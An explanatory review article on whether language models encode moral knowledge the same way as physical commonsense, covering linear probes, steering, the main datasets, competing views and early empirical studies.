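# Do language models encode moral knowledge the way they encode physical commonsense?

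## What it means for a model to encode something, and what is being compared

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Predicting text well takes some grasp of the things people write about. This includes physical commonsense, which is everyday knowledge of objects, space and what can physically happen. It also includes moral knowledge, which here means knowledge of what people judge right or wrong, whether or not moral facts exist. An anthropologist can know a village's taboos in this sense without sharing them.

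Early researchers of each kind of knowledge doubted whether text could teach it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, cited the philosophical distinction between what is and what should be, and thought it far from obvious that training on text would teach a model much about the latter. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, worried that people seldom write down physical facts that everyone already knows, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

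Models have since turned out to learn a good deal of both moral and physical knowledge, so the question is now what form that knowledge takes inside the model. The answer matters for value learning, the project of getting an AI system to acquire human values from data and act on them. If models encode moral knowledge much as they encode physical knowledge, methods that work for one may also work for the other.

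### Activations, layers and directions

The models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its activation, and revises that list through a stack of processing steps, or layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer's work as a sum:

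h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's numbers separately. Each layer takes a running total, called the residual stream, as input and adds to it. Most of the experiments on moral and physical knowledge take their measurements from the residual stream.

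Usually no single number in the list stands for a concept such as "heavy" or "cruel", because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, and single numbers respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which a concept is thought to vary. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction v, they multiply the matching entries and add up the results, which gives the projection v·h. A property has a linear encoding if it can be read from projections onto one or a few directions.

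Researchers dispute how many concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, that directions describe some concepts well. They find good support for the weak hypothesis and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. Researchers therefore have to establish linearity separately for each property, moral or physical.

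### Finding a direction and pushing along it

One common method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a property off frozen activations. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, use the standard form for yes-or-no questions:

P(yes) = σ(w·h + b)

Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples without changing the language model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the result can serve as a probability. The weights w are the direction, and the probe's boundary lies where w·h + b equals zero. For a quantity such as latitude, the probe omits σ and uses w·h + b as its prediction.

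The other method needs no training. It averages the activations of two groups of texts and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(group A) − mean(group B)

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions for types of moral concern this way, then scaled each to length 1. On the physical side, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, took matched pairs of sentences, subtracted the activations within each pair and averaged the results, which is equivalent. This is one of the few places where the two literatures use the same method.

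Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes. This is steering:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets how hard to push, and its sign sets which way.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's activations had only two entries. Three sentences about acts that people call wrong have the activations (1, 2), (3, 3) and (5, 4), and three sentences about acceptable acts have (1, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 2). The group means are (3, 3) and (3, 1), so the difference of means is (0, 2), which is (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Projecting an activation onto this direction gives its second entry, so the wrong acts score 2, 3 and 4 and the acceptable ones score 0, 1 and 2. Because each group has a sentence that scores 2, no cut-off on this axis sorts all six correctly.

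A trained probe can do better. With w = (−1, 2) and b = −1, the sentence at (1, 2) gets the score −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. The other two wrong acts also score 2, and all three acceptable acts score −2. Applying σ turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The probe does better because it has learned to subtract the first entry, which rises with the second in both groups (it might track sentence length, for example). The two methods use the same data but return directions about 27 degrees apart, so "the" moral direction in a model is a loose term.

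The acceptable act at (3, 1) scores −2. Steering it along v = (0, 1) with α = 2 moves its activation to (3, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 3), which scores −3 + 6 − 1 = 2. The activation reaches the boundary at α = 1 and is past it at α = 2. None of these numbers would change if the groups were relabeled "impossible events" and "possible events".

The experiment runs the remaining layers on h' and checks whether the model's answer changes. The crossing itself proves nothing about the model, because a large enough push in that direction will move any point over the probe's line.

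### Four separate questions

People often say that a model "encodes" a property when they have evidence for only one of several things the word can mean. At least four questions need separate tests, and a property can pass one test but fail another.

High probe accuracy is the usual evidence that a property can be read from a model's activations, but a probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes. One check is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Another is a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the words of the text, not the activations. If the baseline does nearly as well as the probe, the probe may be picking up little more than vocabulary.

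**Does the model use it?** Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer touches, and a probe will read those just as happily. Steering is one test of use. Deletion is another, and it removes from each activation whatever lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the toy case, this deletion turns (3, 3) into (3.6, 1.8) and gives all six sentences the same score, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the model's answers then get worse, the deleted information mattered. If they stay the same, it may still have mattered, because the model may hold the information in a second place, as Barez and colleagues point out. The probe's weights alone can't show whether the information matters either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller components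 and found that the components best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

Testing under distribution shift checks whether a probe still works on text that differs from its training text in source, template or wording. Lepori and colleagues found their directions using events that break the laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, then tested them on events that break the rules of biology, such as a person being born with two wings. In checks after their main experiments, Xu and colleagues found that their moral probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates.

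An encoding is compositional if the representation of a complex case can be predicted from the representations of its parts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives two cases in which a woman lies to her parents, one to protect her younger brother and one to humiliate him. The lie is the same in both, and the verdict depends on how it combines with the motive. Researchers in this area call two different tests "compositional". The more demanding test predicts the activation of the whole from the activations of the parts. The easier one only checks whether a probe still gets the verdict right when no strongly moral word reveals it.

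### What falls under each kind of knowledge

"Physical knowledge" covers tasks that have little in common. The most purely geometric is locating places on a map, where a probe predicts latitude and longitude from a model's activation for a place name.

Spatial relations between objects differ in that they hold only within a described scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) covers relations such as "above", "left of" and "behind". According to *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), a model has to do at least two things to say whether X is to the left or right of Y: recover where both objects are, and keep track of which one the question is about and which one is the reference point.

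Much of the work on object properties, such as size, shape and material, tests a model's answers without examining its activations. *POSQA* (2023), a set of questions about the sizes of objects, is one example.

Another physical task is judging whether an event is possible. Lepori and colleagues use four grades, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because a sentence describing that makes no sense in any world. Of the physical tasks, this one is the closest in form to moral judgment, since both involve judging a whole described event.

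Moral knowledge also has several parts. The simplest task is noticing that a text is morally loaded, for example telling "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". This differs from judging whether an act is good or bad, because good acts, such as handing in a lost wallet, are morally loaded too.

Telling types of moral concern apart is harder. A model might separate moral from neutral text perfectly without distinguishing betrayal from cruelty. Most studies take their types from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory with five or six "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. The theory also predicts that care and fairness form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a companion to Reblitz-Richardson's paper, distinguishes a binary encoding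 of moral against neutral from a structured one with a direction for each foundation. Yu and colleagues also contrast moral concerns with social norms, conventions that most people would not consider it immoral to break.

The last task is judging whether an act is right or wrong, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a model "knows" morality. In all three moral tasks, the wording usually carries valence, meaning that it describes something pleasant or unpleasant. Betrayal, for example, is both wrong and unpleasant to read about. A probe that seems to detect wrongness may therefore be detecting unpleasantness, and a good experiment has to distinguish the two.

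### The datasets and the models

ETHICS, the dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, has over 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The tasks are quite different. In the commonsense part, a model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done something. In the utilitarian part, it ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person involved, which is close to a pure test of valence. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote the examples, and the researchers removed those on which other raters disagreed so that only clear-cut cases remained. In experiments that use ETHICS, "wrong" therefore means what most such raters would call wrong in clear-cut cases.

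*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) collects short rules of thumb that describe what people expect of one another in everyday situations. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) builds on it with 12,000 seven-sentence stories written by crowdworkers. Each story gives a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral way of carrying out the intention, and the consequence of each.

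Emelin and colleagues told their writers to avoid morally charged words when describing the actions, but the classifiers they trained still picked up cues. A classifier given only the action labelled 84% of actions correctly when the test stories involved unfamiliar norms, and 79% when the test actions contained none of the most telling words. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifier was also given the norm, the context and the consequence. Emelin and colleagues attribute this to the writers' habit of giving good deeds happy endings, which meant the mood of the ending was enough to classify the action. A probe on frozen activations could use the same shortcut, although these classifiers were trained on the task end to end.

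The moral foundations vignettes are one-sentence scenes that psychologists wrote for use with people. Each describes a violation of one foundation, with sentence structure and complexity controlled, according to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* reprints some of the items, including a zoo trainer who jabs a dolphin to make it perform (care) and a boy who skips a queue because his friend works there (fairness). Yu and colleagues used a language model to expand the set to about 200 scenarios per foundation, and people checked the results.

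The best-known dataset for physical commonsense is PIQA, in which Bisk and colleagues pair an everyday goal with two solutions, one of them wrong. In one example, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the solutions are to cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or with a hair net. PIQA has over 16,000 training examples, and in about 60% of them the two solutions differ by only a word or two, which leaves less room for the vocabulary shortcuts that affect moral datasets. People scored 95% when it came out, and the best model of 2019 scored 77%, though those scores are now out of date.

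Nearly all the evidence about activations comes from open models, because researchers can download their weights and then read or alter their activations. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Reblitz-Richardson worked with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, Lepori and colleagues with models of up to 13 billion, Yu and colleagues with models of 7 to 70 billion, and Xu and colleagues with models of 4 to 72 billion. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of each model, a base version trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to act as an assistant.

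All of these models are well behind the strongest current ones, and scale can change the findings. Lepori and colleagues saw a marked break at about 2 billion parameters, below which their directions carried over poorly to new datasets. Findings from models with 7 or 70 billion parameters may not hold for the systems most people use today.

### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal encoding

If one paper reports a moral probe with 95% accuracy and another reports a probe that predicts the coordinates of cities about as well, we can't conclude that the model encodes moral knowledge and city locations equally well, because the tasks are too different.

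Probes can easily detect moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 240 sentence pairs that differ in one morally loaded word, using snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model taken during its training. The probes averaged about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, early in training, and stayed near that level through step 36,000. Guessing would give 50%, but a classifier that saw only the words reached 86%, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the probes' accuracy.

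A probe that predicts a city's coordinates has to output two continuous numbers, so it has no 50% baseline to start from, and a list of words gives little clue to the position of a city that was not in the training set. Researchers also usually score such probes on a different scale, by their error or by the share of variation they explain. We can learn more about the activations from a success at this task than from a similar-looking figure for moral content.

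The problem also arises within the moral domain. On Reblitz-Richardson's harder pairs, which are about protecting or humiliating a brother, probe accuracy levelled off at about 77%, while the word-only classifier reached 63%. Accuracy was much higher on the easier task of spotting loaded words, but the probe's margin over the word-only classifier was smaller, roughly 10 points against 14. Which task the model appears to do better on therefore depends on whether we compare accuracy or how much the activations add beyond the words.

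A fair comparison between the two domains would use the same model, answer format, strength of lexical baseline and method of reducing a sentence to one activation. Hardly any study does this. For example, Yu and colleagues use the activation of the last token, Lepori and colleagues use that of the closing full stop, and Reblitz-Richardson averages the activations of all the tokens.

Even the closest match available, possible or impossible against right or wrong, involves two different scoring rules. Lepori and colleagues compare two sentences and count a success if the correct one projects further along the direction. The probes of Xu and colleagues have to label each example by itself, with a fixed cut-off. The toy example shows how much this can matter. No cut-off along the difference of means sorted all six sentences. But when the sentences are paired by their first entry, the wrong act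 projects further than the acceptable one every time (2 against 0, 3 against 1 and 4 against 2). The same direction in the same activations therefore scores 100% when sentences are compared in pairs and below 100% with any fixed cut-off.

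## Three answers to the question

On the sameness view, a model could encode right and wrong the same way it encodes heavy and light, since it learns both from text by the same procedure. On the difference view, it encodes them differently, because physical descriptions are about one shared world, whereas moral descriptions depend on who is speaking. On the unevenness view, this contrast is exaggerated: a language model has never handled physical objects, so its physical knowledge may be as patchy as its moral knowledge. Few authors defend any of these views in full, and most of the arguments come from people who worked on only one of the two domains.

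### The case for sameness

Training works the same way on a repair manual as on a sermon, and the same layers process both. A model has limited capacity, so it does best by storing regularities that help it predict many texts, and moral language has plenty of them. In writing, anger, apology or revenge often follows a betrayal, much as broken pieces follow a dropped glass.

A short calculation shows why a model might store both kinds of regularity as directions. To predict the next token y after a text x, the model multiplies its final activation λ(x) by a vector γ(y) that belongs to y, then converts the results into probabilities:

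Pr(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Dividing the probability of one word by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves:

log [Pr("wrong" | x) / Pr("fine" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("wrong") − γ("fine"))

The right-hand side is a projection onto a fixed direction. If λ(x) were (2, 1) and the difference between the two word vectors were (1, 2), the projection would be 4, and "wrong" would be about 55 times as probable as "fine". The algebra is the same for "heavy" and "light", so at the last layer the log-odds between any two words are linear in λ(x), whatever the words are about.

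A concept such as wrongness involves more than one pair of words, so Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) gave a more general definition, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates. A direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if adding it to the activation makes that attribute more probable and leaves unrelated attributes alone. The second condition is:

Pr(z | ℓ + αℓₘ) = Pr(z | ℓ)

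Here ℓ is the activation, ℓₘ the direction for attribute m, and z any unrelated attribute. This standard is demanding for morality because unpleasantness and wrongness can vary separately. A visit to the dentist, for example, is unpleasant but not wrong. A direction that made a text more unpleasant as well as more wicked would therefore not count as a direction for wrongness.

The definition also needs a choice of coordinates. Suppose we replace every γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀), where A is an invertible matrix and γ₀ a constant vector, and make the compensating change to λ(x). The matrix cancels when the two are multiplied, and the constant shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But the angles between directions change. Park and colleagues choose the coordinates in which unrelated concepts are at right angles. Anyone who reports that a model's moral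 and physical directions are perpendicular or parallel therefore has to say which coordinates they used.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical explanation of why training would produce such directions for whole concepts. It uses a simplified setting in which hidden concepts generate the text, and shows that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, together favour linear representations there. The argument does not depend on what the concepts are, so it seems reasonable to assume by default that models encode moral knowledge and physical commonsense in the same way. This is only a default, partly because people mean different things by linearity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of versions that differ on which representations count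 as the same.

A second argument starts from the world that the text describes. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". To predict how a gear will affect the rest of a machine, for example, we need its angle of rotation but not the positions of its atoms. Wentworth's hypothesis is that for much of the physical world, a short summary of a thing captures whatever matters about it from far away. People's concepts would be such summaries, and a wide range of learning systems, including ones built quite unlike a brain, would arrive at similar ones.

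Gears and trees are easy cases. Human values might qualify too, for two reasons. First, people care about things at this level of description. They want the tree to survive or the promise to be kept, and have no opinion about individual atoms. Wentworth calls concepts like these the inputs to human values, and a system that had learned them would at least have the vocabulary people use to state what they want. Second, people are part of the world, and their values help predict what they will do and write. A short summary of human values could therefore be worth learning for the same reason as the gear's angle. Wentworth is less sure about values themselves than about their inputs, because values can differ so much between cultures, but the possibility that values qualify is part of his argument that alignment might come by default.

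The natural abstraction hypothesis is hard to test on language models because they learn from human writing, and so would pick up human concepts even if no other kind of mind ever arrived at them. *Natural Abstractions*, a review, supplied formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theoretical results but also criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. For the question of how models encode morality, though, a weaker claim may be enough, namely that if human writing contains one compact concept of wrongness, a model trained on that writing can learn it, whether or not other kinds of mind would arrive at it.

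### The case for difference

The difference view disputes that human writing contains one such concept. Physical descriptions constrain each other. If an anvil is heavier than a kettle and a kettle is heavier than a spoon, then the anvil is heavier than the spoon, no matter who writes about them. A sailor and a baker who have never met both describe iron as sinking. Writers' physical mistakes are mostly unrelated, so they tend to average out over many texts.

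Physical facts do not settle moral descriptions the way they settle physical ones. Two writers can agree on every physical detail of a strike or a divorce and still describe it in opposite moral terms, and more text will not show that either made a mistake. While the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, the concept of justice also depends on human instincts, the history of particular societies, and who is making the complaint.

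This argument accepts the premise that one training objective governs everything, and tries to get the opposite conclusion from it. Suppose a model predicts whether a text will call an act wrong. Writing s for the kind of speaker, the best prediction is:

Pr("wrong" | act, text) = sum over s of Pr(s | text) × Pr("wrong" | act, s)

For "heavy", the last factor is much the same for every speaker, so the model can ignore s. That factor often varies with the speaker for "wrong", so a model that predicts well has to infer from the text who is speaking and then apply what such people say. It would then store a record of who says what, without holding any consistent standard. The earlier calculation does not rule this out, because the activation λ(x) depends on everything in the text, including clues about the author. The odds of "wrong" against "fine" would still lie along a fixed direction in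 a model that had only learned to imitate each speaker in turn.

For *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 students in person and 234 people online the same yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I eat meat?" Their scores, converted into percentages, show that about 50% of the students and 90% of the online group said yes to eating meat. About 15% of the students and 50% of the online group said yes to having a gun for self-defence. A model that gave the two groups equal weight would put eating meat at 70%, which is neither group's opinion.

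The same poll also supports the standard reply that people agree widely on ordinary cases. Nearly everyone in both groups approved of greeting a friend. None of the students and about 10% of the online group said yes to killing people, but some of those yes answers were probably careless, since about 20% of the online group also said yes to harming people. That much carelessness would not explain the gaps over meat and guns. For killing, stealing and greeting, though, the answer hardly depends on the speaker, so the sum over speakers reduces to a single answer, as it does for weight. Much everyday moral talk is about acts like these. The poll is small, and the two groups answered in different settings, but it suggests a compromise in which a model encodes something like a single standard for ordinary acts and a record of who says what for contested ones.

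If so, the usual datasets favor the sameness view. ETHICS, for example, includes only clear-cut cases, where even supporters of the difference view would expect little difference.

Changing the speaker is a better test of whether models track speakers, and several groups have used language as a proxy for the speaker. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. One model's preferences varied by language and differed from human preferences, sometimes strongly. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compared models' scores on the moral foundations across languages. Scores in other languages did not follow the English pattern, even though English dominates the training data. The paper interprets this as adaptation to each language's moral outlook.

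Variation by itself is weak support for that interpretation, because a model that answered at random would vary too. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* also found that scores differed between models for the same language. If the models were recording what Arabic speakers say, their scores in Arabic should not depend much on which company trained them. Variation supports the difference view only if it matches real differences between people, and in the Moral Machine study it often did not.

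Another approach is to change the training text. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, took a network that turns sentences into vectors and retrained it on different bodies of writing: Reuters news from three periods between 1987 and 2009, books from the sixteenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a mixture of religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries. The network's moral scores changed with the source, as we would expect on the difference view. However, the experiments did not test whether physical judgments, such as a house being bigger than a chair, stayed the same.

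Supporters of sameness respond to this variation by pointing out that physical descriptions also depend on a point of view. A cup to the left of a plate, for example, is to the right of it for someone sitting opposite. A model can track the layout and the viewpoint separately, so perhaps it can track acts and speakers separately too. But a simple rule converts a description from one viewpoint to the other, and it is not obvious that any rule does the same for different cultures' verdicts on eating beef.

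Moral Foundations Theory offers a candidate. If people share the same few concerns and differ in how much each one counts, a verdict might have roughly this form:

verdict(act, s) = sum over foundations k of weightₖ(s) × violationₖ(act)

A model could then encode how far an act violates care, loyalty or sanctity once, for all speakers, and adjust only the weights. Most moral knowledge would then be encoded the same way as physical knowledge. If two cultures also disagree about what counts as a violation, such as whether a joke is disloyal, the second factor depends on s as well, and the model can share less across speakers. One of the main disagreements between the two views is therefore how much of moral disagreement is about weights.

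### The case for unevenness

Both sides of that argument assume that a model's physical knowledge is sound. But a model learns about objects only from text and, as Bisk and colleagues feared, people seldom write down the obvious. They write what seems worth saying, which is often the exceptions. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) gives the example of an obvious fact that someone who can walk around inside a house must be smaller than it.

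Writing about the physical world is also mixed with fiction and figurative language. Novels, jokes and myths contain flying carpets and talking wolves, and far more sentences call hearts heavy than call bricks heavy. To predict whether a pig will fly, a model has to infer what kind of text it is processing. This is the same problem of the unknown speaker that the difference view treats as special to morality.

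Training text may hold better evidence about some moral matters, such as theft, than about some physical ones, such as the feel of wet clay. A sentence that condemns a theft is itself one of the moral judgments a model has to learn about, whereas a sentence about clay only describes the clay. People also write at great length about wrongdoing, in court records, novels and advice columns.

According to the unevenness view, how well a language model encodes physical or moral knowledge depends on what people write down. Models would therefore do well on some physical properties and fail on others, and the same would be true of moral concerns. Even models trained on physical measurements, without language, can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, so direct contact with the physical world would not guarantee an even encoding.

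The best objection is that texts describe a shared physical world, so a learner can infer facts they leave out. If texts reveal that people fit inside cars and cars fit inside garages, a model can infer that garages are larger than people without reading a comparison of the two. Missing moral judgments are harder to infer, since the related judgments may come from people with different standards. Experiments can test whether models actually make these physical inferences, and two groups tried to do so in 2019.

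### Early studies of physical knowledge

Forbes and colleagues separated three kinds of knowledge a model might encode: what properties objects have, what people do with objects, and which actions go with which properties. Someone with the third kind can infer that an unfamiliar object uses electricity if people plug it in. They paid online workers to label every pairing of 514 objects with 50 properties, three times each. They also collected labels for 1,024 objects in photographs, including the actions people would take with each. The task was always to judge whether two items go together, and many of the test objects did not appear in training.

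The strongest model in the study was BERT, a transformer from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most of the true pairings and proposes few false ones. Each score is an average over properties, except in the task that pairs objects with actions, where it is an average over actions.

| Pairing | Coin flip | BERT | Human expert |
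|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property, from names alone | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Object and property, labels from photographs | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Object and action | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Action and property | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

BERT did reasonably well when the question included an object, but no better than a coin flip when it had to connect actions with properties directly. (Averaged over actions, the results in the last row look a little better: 0.36 for BERT, 0.24 for a coin flip and 0.65 for the expert.) Forbes and colleagues suggest that this is because words for an object's properties and uses appear near its name, but people rarely write sentences that link the properties to the uses.

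This result fits the unevenness view, because BERT predicted some properties perfectly and others not at all, with little in between. It did best on properties related to an object's function and worst on perceptual ones, such as smoothness. How often a word occurs in ordinary text made no clear difference, so Forbes and colleagues concluded that more data would not help and new designs would be needed. That forecast now looks wrong, since much larger transformers trained on much more text later did far better at physical commonsense. The experiment is also limited as evidence about encoding, because BERT did well only when the researchers retrained the whole network on the task. The scores therefore measure what BERT could learn to do, not what a probe could read from its frozen activations.

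Goel, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *How Pre-trained Word Representations Capture Commonsense Physical Comparisons*, used frozen embeddings (vectors that stand for words) from BERT and two older systems, GloVe and ELMo. They fed the embeddings for each pair of objects to a small probe, which predicted whether the first object was greater than, less than or about equal to the second in size, weight, strength, rigidity or speed. They trained the probes on only about 100 comparisons per attribute.

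Accuracy averaged 75% to 78%, depending on the embeddings. Guessing gives 33%, and probes given only one of the two words reached about 66%, because some objects are nearly always the bigger one. GloVe, which gives each word a single vector whatever its context, did slightly better than BERT. A linear probe came within about one point of a more complex one. The probes got at most a third of the comparisons right when the objects were about equal in size or weight, though such cases made up only a tenth of the training data.

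Goel and colleagues then tested the size probes on another dataset, in which only a third of the words had appeared in the probes' training data. There were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored 88% to 91%, compared with 84% for an earlier system that used both images and text. Probes limited to one word scored 65% to 74%, so the full probes were using more than the fact that elephants are big. This is some evidence that an object's embedding encodes its rough size even when the object was not in the probe's training data.

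Goel and colleagues also report that the probes had learned one consistent ordering of all the objects. Part of that comes from the design. If a linear probe works on the difference between two embeddings e₁ and e₂, then:

w·(e₁ − e₂) = w·e₁ − w·e₂

The probe in effect gives each object a single number and compares the two, so the resulting order is always consistent but not necessarily correct. The ranking did about as well as the full probe on every comparison except the near-ties, so one number per object, read along one direction, captured most of the information the probe used about size or weight.

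### Early studies of moral knowledge

Work on the moral side began in the same year. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. They put an action into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and measured whether each question lay closer to a yes or to a no:

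bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

The function cos scales two vectors to length 1 and projects one onto the other. A higher bias is supposed to mean that the action is more acceptable.

To test the method, Jentzsch and colleagues scored about 20,000 verbs by how close their word vectors lay to lists of positive and negative words, then kept the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative. The average bias was −0.007 for the positive verbs and −0.369 for the negative ones. The bias scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the word-list scores (1 would be perfect agreement). Both sets of scores came from text, so the correlation doesn't measure agreement with human judgment. Picking verbs from the two extremes also makes a correlation look stronger than it would be over verbs in general.

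The verbs are a bigger problem. The positive list includes "picnic", "brunch" and "sightsee", and the negative list includes "rot", "stink" and "suppurate". These verbs describe pleasant and unpleasant things, and only some of the verbs on the negative list describe wrongs. Jentzsch and colleagues confirmed the lists with a dictionary of emotional tone. That was a sensible check for their purposes, but it suggests that the study measured emotional tone rather than moral wrongness.

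Jentzsch and colleagues concluded that a system which learns enough to understand and produce language will also learn to make human-like choices between right and wrong, which is close to the sameness view. They also ran a small test outside morality, in which the encoder ranked things to put in the toaster. Bread came first, then old pizza, then "my hamster". The same method worked on a practical question and a moral one, although the hamster's low rank could reflect knowledge about cooking, knowledge about cruelty, or just how rarely texts mention hamsters and toasters together.

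The 2020 version of *The Moral Choice Machine* added context to the verbs. Killing time scored higher than killing mosquitoes, which scored higher than killing people. Oddly, "torture prisoners" scored as an approved action and "pursue the truth" as a disapproved one, and eating meat and being vegetarian both scored as disapproved. Schramowski and colleagues discuss several of these odd results.

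Meanwhile, the group had turned to BERT in the preprint *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019). The 2021 study built on this work by computing a moral direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Schramowski and colleagues put selected good, bad and neutral verbs into question templates, averaged the embeddings for each verb and ran PCA on the averages. They took the first component, m, as the moral direction and scored any phrase with embedding u by its projection, u·m.

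These scores correlated at 0.78 with the 29 students' answers and at 0.79 with those of the 234 people online. Unlike the 2019 figure, these correlations measure agreement with people. The direction also identified the better of two statements in 84% of 966 pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS, without training on that dataset. Some pairs differed only slightly, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person.

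However, the result depended largely on the choice of verbs. The first component explained about 26% of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the researchers picked verbs at random, it explained about 15%, and the scores then correlated moderately or not at all with people's answers. So PCA produced a moral axis because the researchers had supplied verbs that differed mainly in how good or bad they were. Some phrases also got the wrong score. Helping old people scored 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, though people rated it 0.8 or 0.9, and eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing.

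Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. BERT scored the words GPT-2 was about to produce, and the filter removed those that would make the text score too low. Without the filter, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of toxic prompts; with the filter at a middle setting, it did so for 31%. The direction is therefore useful for measuring text, but this result is not evidence that BERT or GPT-2 relies on such a direction in its own processing, because the filter worked on GPT-2 from outside.

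*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. It started with XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, and averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a sentence. The resulting scores barely correlated with people's answers (−0.30 to 0.10). Training the model further to produce good sentence embeddings raised the correlations to between 0.74 and 0.86. The 2021 study also used such embeddings, so the moral direction it found belonged to a model with extra training and may not exist in plain BERT.

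The extra training may have created the moral direction, or it may have made moral information already in the model more prominent. PCA returns only the largest source of variation, so a failure means that morality was not the largest, and a trained probe might still have found it. A few models did well without extra training, including a Chinese version of BERT with a correlation of 0.70, which suggests that at least some models already had the information.

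Hämmerl and colleagues next scored lines from film subtitles and found that the models' scores depended heavily on single words. An English model gave "Traitors ... like you!" a positive score, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave a positive score to the German for "pure poison", perhaps because the German word for poison is "Gift". It also scored strangling as strongly positive, for no apparent reason. The models repeatedly had trouble with negation, so the researchers had to reword several items of a moral questionnaire to get coherent answers.

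Only the questionnaire addressed culture. Hämmerl and colleagues compared the models' scores on five moral foundations with survey data from China, the Czech Republic, Germany and the United States. The models' scores differed by language, but the pattern did not match the differences between people. This counts against a simple version of the difference view, in which a model learns what speakers of each language believe. It also does little to support the sameness view, because the models had not learned one coherent standard. However, language is only a rough guide to culture, and models that misread "Gift" may have been too weak to show either pattern.

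Of these early studies on moral knowledge, the last is the most similar to the work on physical commonsense. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which ranks scenarios by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple versus eating a laundry pod. They ran PCA on embeddings from several models and fitted a simple classifier to the components. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the first component alone was enough to identify the more pleasant scenario 74% of the time. BERT had scored about 75% after training on the task. The best result, with 300 components, was 82%. GPT-4 had reached 88% in another group's tests by answering questions.

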